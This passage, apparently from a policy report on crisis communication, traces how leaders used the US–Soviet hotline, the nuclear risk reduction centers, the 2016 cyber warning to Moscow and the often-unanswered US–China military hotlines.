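Accounts of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war disagree on whether the leaders used the hotline. On 25 October, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev cancelled public appearances within 15 minutes of each other, and reporters guessed that they had been in touch over the link, according to an old news item reprinted by Dawn (2023). DW's *Ukraine war* quotes the historian Bernd Greiner as saying that leaders never used the link in acute situations and relied on ordinary telephones in 1967 and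 1973, but the published messages show that they used it in both wars.

Shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that an attack was imminent and suggested that Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, consult Moscow over the hotline. Dobrynin telephoned through the White House switchboard instead. Nixon and Brezhnev, who had met at two summits and wrote to each other often, also kept to their usual channels for the first two weeks of the war. Those channels were by then faster than the hotline. Simon and Simon count 30 messages between the two leaders that month, 22 by ordinary diplomatic routes and eight over the hotline.

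The main messages at the height of the crisis, in Washington time, were these:

| Time | Message | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 12:36 p.m. | Brezhnev protests that Israel has broken the ceasefire | Hotline |
| 23 October, 1:10 p.m. | Nixon promises to insist that Israel respect it | Hotline |
| 24 October, 10:00 p.m. | Brezhnev proposes a joint force and says he may otherwise act alone | Embassy |
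| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | Nixon replies | Embassy |
| 25 October | Brezhnev answers, accepting observers | Embassy |
| 26 October, 11:35 p.m. | Brezhnev complains about the American alert and asks for joint action | Hotline |
| 27 October, 1:00 a.m. | Nixon promises to raise supplies for the trapped Egyptian army | Hotline |
| 27 October, 8:55 a.m. | Nixon reports that Israel has let a convoy through | Probably hotline |

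The message of 24 October caused the alert, so its channel matters most. Markings on the surviving copies suggest that it was not sent over the hotline. The copy of Brezhnev's protest in the Office of the Historian's *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* has "HOTLINE" written at the top and is classified "Top Secret; Sensitive; Specat". His hotline message of 26 October has the same classification. The copy of the 24 October message has no classification and no hotline label. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) also distinguishes Brezhnev's hotline protests from the "letter" that prompted the alert. The archive folder doesn't help identify the channel, because Kissinger's staff kept hotline and embassy messages in the same files.

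It is less certain that Nixon's last message went over the hotline. The Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* does not label it a hotline message, but Simon and Simon count it as one. They are probably right, because Kissinger's deputy sent Dobrynin a copy afterwards, and Dobrynin would not have needed one if the message had gone through him.

### How the message of 24 October led to a nuclear alert

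The Security Council had called for a ceasefire on 22 October, after Kissinger and Brezhnev agreed on the text in Moscow. Israeli troops kept advancing and surrounded Egypt's Third Army near the Suez Canal. Brezhnev told Nixon over the hotline that it was "more obvious to you" why Israel had been allowed this "treachery". He had reason to be suspicious. Burr concludes from the American documents that Kissinger had given the Israelis a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire.

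Nixon answered within 34 minutes, and the Council passed a second resolution that day, but the fighting went on. On 24 October Nixon assured Brezhnev that Israel had stopped, which was untrue. Brezhnev's next message arrived at 10 p.m. and proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire (Office of the Historian, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). Brezhnev wrote that if Nixon would not agree, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

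At 10:20 Kissinger discussed this by telephone with Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff. Nixon was in the worst days of the Watergate scandal, and both men thought the Soviets were exploiting his weakness. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger said. He later wrote that he had wanted to reject the proposal in a way that would shock Moscow out of acting alone. Nixon wrote that he asked the two men to plan a firm reaction because "words were not making our point". The Nixon Foundation (2014) repeats Nixon's justification.

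Senior officials met at the White House and put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. At 11:55 p.m. they sent a message in Nixon's name to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, hoping he would withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops. The reply to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy by messenger at 5:40 the next morning, more than seven and a half hours after his message had arrived.

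A hotline could not have prevented that delay, because officials in Washington wanted to make an impression before they explained themselves. They may also have misread the Soviet message. *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (Radchenko, 2018) cites new evidence that Soviet conduct reflected bad crisis management more than an attempt to undermine American influence. According to the memoirs of the Soviet diplomat Viktor Israelyan, Brezhnev expected Nixon to take the message as a call for joint action.

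The text supports either reading. Brezhnev devoted most of it to cooperation, which he said would be "a good example of our agreed actions in the interest of peace", and one sentence to acting alone. Kissinger found even the form insulting, from the bare "Mr. President" at the top to the demand for an "immediate and clear reply" at the end. Yet in the previous day's hotline message, Brezhnev had also asked for a quick answer and had accused Washington more directly. The greatest difference between the two messages was the threat to act alone, which would have been just as alarming on the hotline.

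The Soviets sent no combat troops. On 25 October Brezhnev answered Nixon through Dobrynin, who wrote in his journal, published by the University of Maryland, that Kissinger was clearly satisfied. The alert may have deterred Moscow, but Washington had also approached Sadat and was pressing Israel, and Brezhnev may never have intended to intervene alone. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

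On 26 October Nixon described Brezhnev's letter at a press conference and took a tough line. Late that evening Brezhnev used the hotline again. He said the alert had surprised him and asked Nixon to keep his promises about joint action. Kissinger recalled that the message began to arrive shortly after 9 p.m., but the Situation Room did not log it until 11:35. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, published by the Office of the Historian, Nixon promised to ask Israel to let food, medicine and blood through to the trapped army. Within hours he could report that a convoy had passed. The exchange was useful, but it came two days after the alert began.

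### From 1971 to the end of the Cold War

Simon and Simon know of eleven Cold War episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the link. One of the better attested is the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, which they examine as a case in *The Hot Line in the Cold War*. They write that this was the leaders' first use of the hotline since the Six-Day War four years earlier. India won, and Pakistan lost its eastern half, which became Bangladesh, so the messages had at most a slight effect on the outcome.

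The evidence that the link was used is weaker for Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Popular lists of hotline uses include both, along with the 1991 Gulf War, usually without the text or time of any message. The wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973 and six exchanges begun by President Jimmy Carter make nine episodes, so Cyprus and Lebanon may be the other two of the eleven. But being on these lists proves little, because they also include the Kennedy assassination, which the official record contradicts.

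Carter's messages are much better documented. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, traced ten, perhaps twelve, messages between him and Brezhnev, all in exchanges that Carter began.

| Date | Carter's subject | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | Nuclear arms talks | Replied by ordinary channels; Soviet officials privately asked Carter not to use the link this way |
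| October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Agreed to cooperate and asked Carter to restrain Israel |
| February 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | Told him to direct his appeal to China |
| September 1979 | A Soviet brigade in Cuba | Refused to remove it |
| December 1979 | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Rejected the demand to withdraw |
| December 1980 | A possible Soviet invasion of Poland | Did not reply |

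In February 1979 Carter used the link after China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had visited the United States shortly before the attack, and Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that he and Deng had not planned it together. The link was fast and private, but Carter left that assurance out of his message. Instead, he lectured Brezhnev on the use of force and urged restraint. Brezhnev asked in reply whether the timing was "a simple coincidence".

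The Cuban case was worse because Carter did not privately believe in the emergency he was describing. The brigade had been in Cuba since 1962, and his advisers had told him the problem was an American intelligence oversight. Brezhnev called the story contrived and said the Soviet training centre would stay.

On 29 December 1979 Carter told Brezhnev that the invasion of Afghanistan was "a clear threat to peace" and that the Soviet Union must withdraw promptly or damage U.S.-Soviet relations worldwide. Brezhnev replied the same day that the matter concerned only Moscow and Kabul. Carter then said on television that Brezhnev was not telling the truth. Soviet troops stayed for nine years. The two leaders had no misunderstanding to clear up, and Moscow's reasons for invading, whatever they were, outweighed Carter's threat of worse relations.

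A year later Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, persuaded him to use the link to deter a Soviet invasion of Poland, arguing that they had already used it outside crises. The Soviet Union did not invade, but the 134-word message mainly gave notice of a public statement, so Moscow would have received the warning anyway. Carter had just lost the presidential election, and Brezhnev had little reason to answer him.

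### Whether the link changed outcomes

Two weeks after the Six-Day War, Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, and praised him for starting the hotline exchange, through which they had "managed to alleviate the situation". When Johnson suggested yearly summits, Kosygin replied that the president could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

Simon and Simon made the most ambitious case for the link's importance in 2020. They ask why leaders kept using the hotline once embassies could communicate faster, and why they would believe a message on it that they might have doubted elsewhere. They argue that the link came to stand for trust. Kennedy and Khrushchev had created it after settling a crisis that began with deception, and it reminded their successors that neither side wanted a nuclear war. In their account, a leader who uses the link acts as if he trusts the other leader and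 invites him to act the same way.

They say this works only if both leaders regard the situation as a crisis, the messages stay private between them, and they do not trust each other enough to manage without it. The effect is temporary and fades if actions keep contradicting the messages. As evidence, they cite a change in Kosygin's tone. His letter of 27 May 1967 was accusing, but in his hotline message nine days later he spoke of the shared duty of "all great powers". They see a similar pattern in 1973, when Nixon and Brezhnev relied on personal trust at first and Brezhnev turned to the hotline when that trust began to fail.

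This argument has several problems. Kosygin's interests changed between the two messages, because the war had started and his allies were soon losing it. He needed Johnson's help to stop Israel, which was reason enough to be polite. According to the paper itself, the hotline was still faster than the alternatives on one occasion, apparently in 1967, so speed can explain its use in the paper's leading case. In 2017 the same researchers had also read the opening message quite differently, as a possible diversion, and concluded that Moscow gave the link no special significance.

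The conditions also make the theory hard to test. Brezhnev did not accept that Afghanistan was a superpower crisis, so the hotline's failure then does not count against the theory. But two leaders who agree that they face a common emergency are already close to cooperating. The 1967 and 1973 crises both ended peacefully, though the theory does not attribute this to the hotline alone.

The rival view is that deterrence and pressure on allies, rather than the hotline, kept these crises from escalating. This explains 1973 much better, because neither side sent a hotline message on the night of 24 October that could have restrained Moscow. In both wars the danger passed when Israel stopped advancing, and the link gave neither leader any control over that.

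The link probably made the 1967 crisis safer at two points. It let Johnson explain the flights towards the *Liberty* while they were under way, and on the last morning, 10 June, it let him answer a Soviet threat within the hour, with news that Moscow could soon confirm. This doesn't show that the superpowers would have fought without the link, since the embassies were still working and both governments wanted to stay out of the war. But the Soviet leaders were arguing that day over how to defend Syria, and if Johnson's answer had taken half a day, they might have committed themselves before it arrived.

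## Notices of accidents and cyberattacks between Washington and Moscow

The 1963 hotline agreement did not oblige either government to report anything, so Johnson was acting by choice when he told Kosygin about the aircraft heading for the *Liberty*. In the 1970s and 1980s the two sides committed to reporting particular kinds of events, and then created offices to send and receive the reports. Most of these reports never need a leader's attention.

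### The accidents agreement of 1971

The first of these duties came out of the same arms talks as the satellite hotline. A separate working group negotiated an agreement on nuclear incidents, which the governments signed on 30 September 1971, the same day as the hotline agreement. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the text.

| Event | What each government must do |
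|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | Notify the other immediately; the weapon's owner must try at once to make it harmless or destroy it |
| Missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference | Notify the other immediately |
| A planned missile launch beyond its own territory, towards the other country | Notify the other in advance |
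| Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to reduce the chance of being misread; it may also send or request information |

Each government must report a possible detonation or a warning-system alarm only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that knows about the event decides whether it could. Urgent notices go mainly over the hotline. Either side may send other notices through any channel.

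The duty to report an alarm is probably the hardest to keep. A government that complies has very little time to do so, and it tells its rival what its sensors can see and that they may be faulty. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five missile launches from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023). Under the 1971 agreement Moscow arguably owed Washington an immediate notice, but it does not seem to have sent one. The incident became public only in the 1990s.

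Planned launches are much easier to report because the sender knows the date in advance and the notice reveals little that the other side's satellites would not see anyway. A further agreement in 1988, reprinted in Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009), extended the duty to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area.

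### The convention after Chernobyl

The 1971 agreement covered weapons, so it did not apply when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their plant. The Soviet government first announced the accident publicly that evening.

In September 1986 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where, either directly or through the agency. It must then send details such as the suspected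 cause, the size of the release, the weather and radiation readings.

This trigger is easier to enforce than those of 1971 because neighbouring countries can detect a release with their own instruments. A government that hides a large release will probably be caught, as Moscow was. The convention does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

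### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

American senators were meanwhile pressing for permanent offices to handle warnings between the superpowers. In 1983 a working group started by Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The senators also wanted the two sides to use the centers to discuss nuclear doctrine and to stay in touch during a nuclear terrorism incident.

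The centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create on 15 September 1987 have no crisis-management role and do not replace the hotline, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations, but CIA reports from the time, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, suggest that Moscow limited it. American negotiators had suggested wider uses, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only.

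The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their equipment closely resembled what the hotline used at the time. As on the hotline, each side writes in its own language. Staff in Washington work around the clock, translate each message as it arrives and pass it to the agencies concerned. They also test the line with their Russian counterparts every two hours.

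The two governments agree in advance on the content and format of each kind of notice. For a missile launch, an officer fills in the date, the launch area and the impact area, and the recipient knows where to find each item. Because the content is already agreed, the officer does not need a minister's permission to send the notice. Some proposals for AI channels also include notices with content and formats agreed in advance.

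Either side may also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3 while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". When the United States went to the same alert level in October 1973, it left Moscow trying to work out the reason for hours. The 2001 message was sensible, but nobody can say whether it prevented anything, since relations were fairly good and Russian officials could see the reason for the alert on television.

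### Traffic as the treaties lapsed

The centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. As the governments signed more treaties, they sent the notices those treaties required through the centers, and the American center added more than 50 other partners. Its director, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov counts of the notices it sent and received. The table shows the four agreements with the most notices and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

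| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons) | 2,207 | 2,420 | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | – | – |
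| INF Treaty | 12 | 6 | 2 | – | – | – |

Notices under the INF Treaty stopped after the treaty ended in August 2019, and those under Open Skies stopped after the United States left in November 2020. New START notices continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia sent 891 that year, up from 677 in 2021.

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending its own notices until June, hoping to draw Russia back. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep informally to the treaty's central limits.

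Launch notices survived because they fall under the separate 1988 agreement. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's notice of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, according to Российская газета's *США совместно с 40 странами призвали заранее информировать о запусках ракет* (2026). The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound and said it did not apply to Russia, which already exchanged such notices with the United States (RT). The claim that the two countries exchange notices rests only on Moscow's word, but Washington could easily have contradicted it.

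The remaining notices must be a small fraction of the old traffic, since each country tests only a few strategic missiles in most years. New START notices had also covered routine changes, such as a missile entering or leaving service, and each side could compare many of them with its own satellite pictures. Thousands of such notices gave each government evidence that the other's reports were accurate. The tests sent every two hours show that the line works, but they don't show whether the reports sent over it are true.

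Zhukov and Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, argue that the centers have reduced the risk of misunderstanding. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centers have helped prevent an accidental war. When Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special duty at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States postponed a missile test rather than rely on the usual launch notice.

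### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway. The Russian early-warning system detected it, but the crews did not know what it was. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert, and he and his top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases they could use to order a nuclear strike. It is hard to know how close he came to ordering one. The rocket was flying away from Russia, and the alarm soon passed.

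The Norwegians had followed the established procedure and notified the Russian foreign ministry of the launch. Unlike Khrushchev's letter of October 1962, the notice arrived in good time, but for reasons nobody has established, it never reached the defence ministry or the crews watching for missiles.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction center. That is plausible, because the center is inside the defence ministry and its staff routinely handle launch notices. But the staff would still have had to pass the notice on to the warning crews. A receipt from the center would have shown only that the notice had arrived there, so Norway would have needed confirmation from the crews themselves to be sure they had received it.

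### The cyber arrangements of 2013

In June 2013 the two governments extended the system to cyberattacks. The *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) presents the measures as a new field of confidence building. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes how they were meant to work at three levels.

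Day to day, the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help defend important networks, would exchange technical details of malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. If an incident was serious enough to concern the government, officials could send a formal inquiry through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. For crises, the governments added a secure voice line to the existing hotline system, connecting the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The two officials, Michael Daniel and Nikolay Klimashin, chaired a working group together that November (The American Presidency Project).

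Unlike the 1971 agreement, the announced measures listed no events that a government had to report. They gave each government a way to ask the other about an incident.

### The warning of 31 October 2016

In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party, and WikiLeaks published thousands of them during the presidential campaign. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow several times before using the cyber channel. In early September Obama told Putin in person to "cut it out", as he recalled in DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* (2016). On 7 October his national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a letter threatening severe economic consequences, and the US government publicly blamed Russia for the thefts. Putin's answer, which Rice called "denial and obfuscation", arrived about a week later.

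The message on the cyber channel followed on 31 October, eight days before the election. It was written and apparently went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The Senate committee that later investigated obtained the exchange from the State Department, which runs the American center. Some accounts wrongly describe the message as a telephone call, including WSWS's *Obama threatened war over alleged Russian election hacking* (2016), which says Obama called Putin on the "red phone".

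The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 2020 in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. The American message referred to the public accusation of 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems. NBC News, quoted by WSWS, reported that the message also said the law of armed conflict applied in cyberspace. Rice told the committee that she did not consider using the channel an escalation. Russian officials had often objected that Washington was not using official channels, and the message removed that objection.

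The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, but only three were substantive: the original warning, technical details from Washington, and a reply in which Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. An American official described the Russian response as non-committal, according to a report quoted by emptywheel (2016).

Russian officials say they thoroughly investigated the American requests in this exchange. Oleg Khramov of the Security Council told a newspaper that the first request was "vaguely-worded" and repeated media reports, and that a detailed one with specific internet addresses came only in early 2017 (The Moscow Times (2017)). He said Russia had given "exhaustive answers" and Washington had not followed up. Nikolai Murashov, whose cyber center belongs to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said the center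 had answered before Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2017 (The Moscow Times (2018)).

If Khramov's dates are right, his complaint about the first message has some merit. A government that receives a general accusation has little to investigate, and the election was over by the time the addresses arrived. But even a detailed request would have been of limited use if the Russian state was itself responsible, as American intelligence had concluded.

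Moscow has offered to publish the correspondence, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in 2019 that Washington had refused (The Moscow Times (2019)). The 1987 agreement makes everything sent between the centers confidential unless both governments agree otherwise, so either can block publication. Confidentiality makes it easier to ask awkward questions, but it also means outsiders cannot check how well the other side answered.

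### Whether the warning worked

In December 2016 Obama said Washington had seen no further tampering after his September warning. Avril Haines, his deputy national security adviser, thought the warning had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself.

Later evidence contradicts Obama. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Russian military hackers looked for weaknesses in county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October. Days before the vote, they sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organisations in Florida. The publication of stolen emails and the covert social media campaign also continued. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity".

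Haines's narrower claim is harder to test. Russia is not known to have altered any votes, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it meant to. American agencies had judged on 7 October that altering the count would be extremely difficult, so Russia might have held back even without a warning. The effect of the cyber message is harder still to isolate, because it repeated what Moscow had already heard from Obama and Rice. It did not stop the operation. The 2013 arrangements were meant to keep a misunderstood incident from becoming a crisis, but in this case Washington thought it understood what Russia was doing and wanted it to stop.

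### Why cyberattacks are easier to deny

A notice of a large missile launch is easy to check. Satellites detect the heat of the engine at liftoff and radar follows the missile's path, so within minutes the other side knows roughly where it came from and where it is going. Few governments own such missiles, and none could plausibly say that somebody else had fired one from its territory.

An intrusion into a computer network may go unnoticed for months, and even then investigators can often trace it only to a machine. In their statement of 7 October, American agencies said that most of the scanning of election systems had come from servers operated by a Russian company, but that they were "not now in a position to attribute this activity to the Russian Government". Criminals could have rented the servers, or foreign hackers could have broken into them. The company's records might have settled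 the question, but only the Russian authorities could have demanded them. Moscow could use reports from its own ships to check Johnson's account of the carriers in 1967, but Washington had no comparable way to test Moscow's denial.

Intent is just as hard to determine. In June 2016, senior American officials learned, most of them from a newspaper, that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic Party's network. They took it for ordinary espionage. The break-in would have looked much the same whether the hackers meant to read the emails or publish them. The officials changed their assessment only after the leaks had begun and they had received more intelligence.

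An accuser that shows exactly how it traced an attack also helps the attacker hide the next one, so accusers tend to withhold some evidence. The accused can then call the case vague. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security released declassified technical evidence on 29 December 2016, more than seven weeks after the election. Prosecutors did not indict twelve Russian military intelligence officers until July 2018.

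These difficulties may help explain why governments send so few cyber notices. Daniel's figures show 26 between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with European and Central Asian countries other than Russia, compared with 12,892 under New START. Some of the 26 did not require anyone to admit responsibility. In late 2020 the United States used the European network for the first time, to tell its partners about the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. Those governments could use the information to check their own systems whether or not Russia admitted anything.

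## The unanswered lines between Washington and Beijing

The cyber channel that Washington and Moscow set up in 2013 produced replies, but American officials who try to reach Beijing in a crisis often wait hours or days for one. Sometimes their Chinese counterparts refuse to talk at all. The equipment is not at fault, and Bonnie Glaser, an Asia specialist cited in *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023), blames a disagreement between the two governments over what a military hotline is for.

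### The lines and how a call starts

President Bill Clinton and the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, agreed in October 1997 to connect their offices by telephone. Clinton said the link would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice", according to Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace the negotiations back to a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996. These are the main channels the two governments now have:

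| Channel | Agreed | Who talks | How it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | January 1998 | Naval and air officers | Scheduled meetings |
| Presidential link | April 1998 | The two leaders | Officials arrange a call |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | Defence ministers and senior officers | One side sends a written request |
| Theatre commanders' calls | Resumption agreed November 2023 | Commanders of regional forces | Staffs arrange a call |

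They also agreed on a hotline for incidents in space in 2015 and another for cybercrime in 2016.

The MMCA is a forum where officers discuss safety at sea and in the air, usually in a working group that meets twice a year. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted one of these meetings in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May. The MMCA has no telephone line that a captain could use after a collision with a Chinese ship.

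American defence officials proposed a line between the two militaries in the early 2000s, but it took years to get one. According to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, the talks gained momentum in September 2007, when President George W. Bush raised the matter with his Chinese counterpart, Hu Jintao. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call the following April. He congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister, as Baker reported in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

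The US and Chinese militaries set out the procedure for calls on the Defense Telephone Link in a 2015 annex on crisis calls, which the USC US-China Institute has published. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal, normally 48 hours ahead, with the names of the caller and the person requested, the reason for the call, a suggested time and an alternative. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours and may decline. In a crisis, the caller can skip the 48 hours' notice. If the person requested is unavailable, either side can propose somebody else, including a more junior officer.

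Under the annex, all of this is voluntary, and the two sides should complete an agreed call "preferably within 48 hours" of the proposal and review once a year what happened to every proposed call.

The annex gives Beijing 24 hours to respond. Some accounts, including Knickmeyer's and the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, say 48, but that is the notice for an ordinary call. Even 24 hours is very slow in a crisis, since a government could follow the procedure exactly, leave a request unanswered for most of a day, and then turn it down.

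A telephone call requires both sides to take part, so Chinese officials can keep an American explanation from reaching them by refusing to schedule one. The Moscow link avoided this problem because it carried written messages, which arrive whether or not the recipient wants to hear from the sender.

### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. Clinton telephoned to apologise, but Jiang would not speak to him until 14 May, and he suspended contacts between the two militaries.

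The delay did not keep the American explanation from Jiang, because Clinton had publicly called the bombing a tragic mistake on 8 May. Many Chinese did not believe that explanation anyway. Nobody was expecting a second strike either. Belgrade was an easy test of whether a hotline can prevent a war, but the year-old presidential link still failed to produce a prompt conversation.

### Hainan, 2001

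The next crisis was more dangerous. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese J-8 fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at an air base on the island, and the Chinese military detained its crew of 24. Each government blamed the other's pilot for the collision.

Accounts differ on how long the Americans waited to hear from Beijing. Freeman and McFarland write that the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. The American Foreign Policy Council says Prueher waited 12 hours to meet anyone from the ministry, and that neither the ministry nor the People's Liberation Army (PLA) returned high-level calls. Pacific Forum says China answered no calls for 24 hours, and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, describing "the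 day of phone calls not returned". The 12-hour figure has more support, though the PLA may have stayed silent longer than the ministry.

Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, later wrote that she found her Chinese counterpart, who was on a trip to Argentina, and had the Argentines take a telephone to him at a barbecue. Geographical quotes her as telling him, "Tell your leaders to take our call." It places this after about 12 hours of silence, which is probably too early. Jiang left Beijing for a tour of Latin America on 4 April, so if Rice's counterpart was travelling with him, she reached him several days into the dispute.

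Pacific Forum says that the presidential link was not used after the Hainan collision, although the collision is a standard example of an unanswered hotline. The unanswered calls were ordinary ones from an ambassador and other officials. The South China Morning Post points out that the MMCA, which was meant to prevent such collisions, did not help either. China released the crew after 11 days, once Washington had said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the unauthorised landing.

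The American Foreign Policy Council thinks US officials drew the wrong lesson when they decided they needed faster and more reliable lines, because the problem was that Chinese officials would not answer. That seems right about the first day. But a direct line between the two militaries would still have been useful in 2001, if only because it would have removed any doubt about whom to call.

### From the *Impeccable* to the balloon

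In March 2009, when the Defense Telephone Link was less than a year old, Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told Knickmeyer, "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, says Chinese staff did answer when the Americans tested the line or called with holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then "nothing would happen". That is slightly better than a call to an empty room, because the caller at least learns that the request has arrived.

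In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The ship's crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return and then ignored them. The Pentagon does not seem to have tried the Defense Telephone Link, perhaps because by then it expected little from the line. China gave the drone back after five days.

The most worrying failure came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart, in a week when Chinese forces were firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan. Beijing also cancelled the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings and talks between theatre commanders, calling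 this a countermeasure to Pelosi's trip.

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2022 to resume some of the dialogues that Beijing had broken off. Then a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. An American F-22 shot it down on 4 February 2023. Within hours the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Wei's ministry later said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

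Freeman and McFarland note that American officials thought the two sides had set up the link for exactly this sort of event. But the 2015 annex lets either side refuse, so Wei's refusal did not break a promise.

### The calls that Beijing took

In the autumn of 2020 Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might attack China, or stage a military crisis, to improve his chances in the November election. The Pentagon learned of these fears through Track 2 contacts, unofficial exchanges between the two countries that often involve retired officers. Milley then used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that Trump was planning neither. Freeman and McFarland consider this the link's clearest success.

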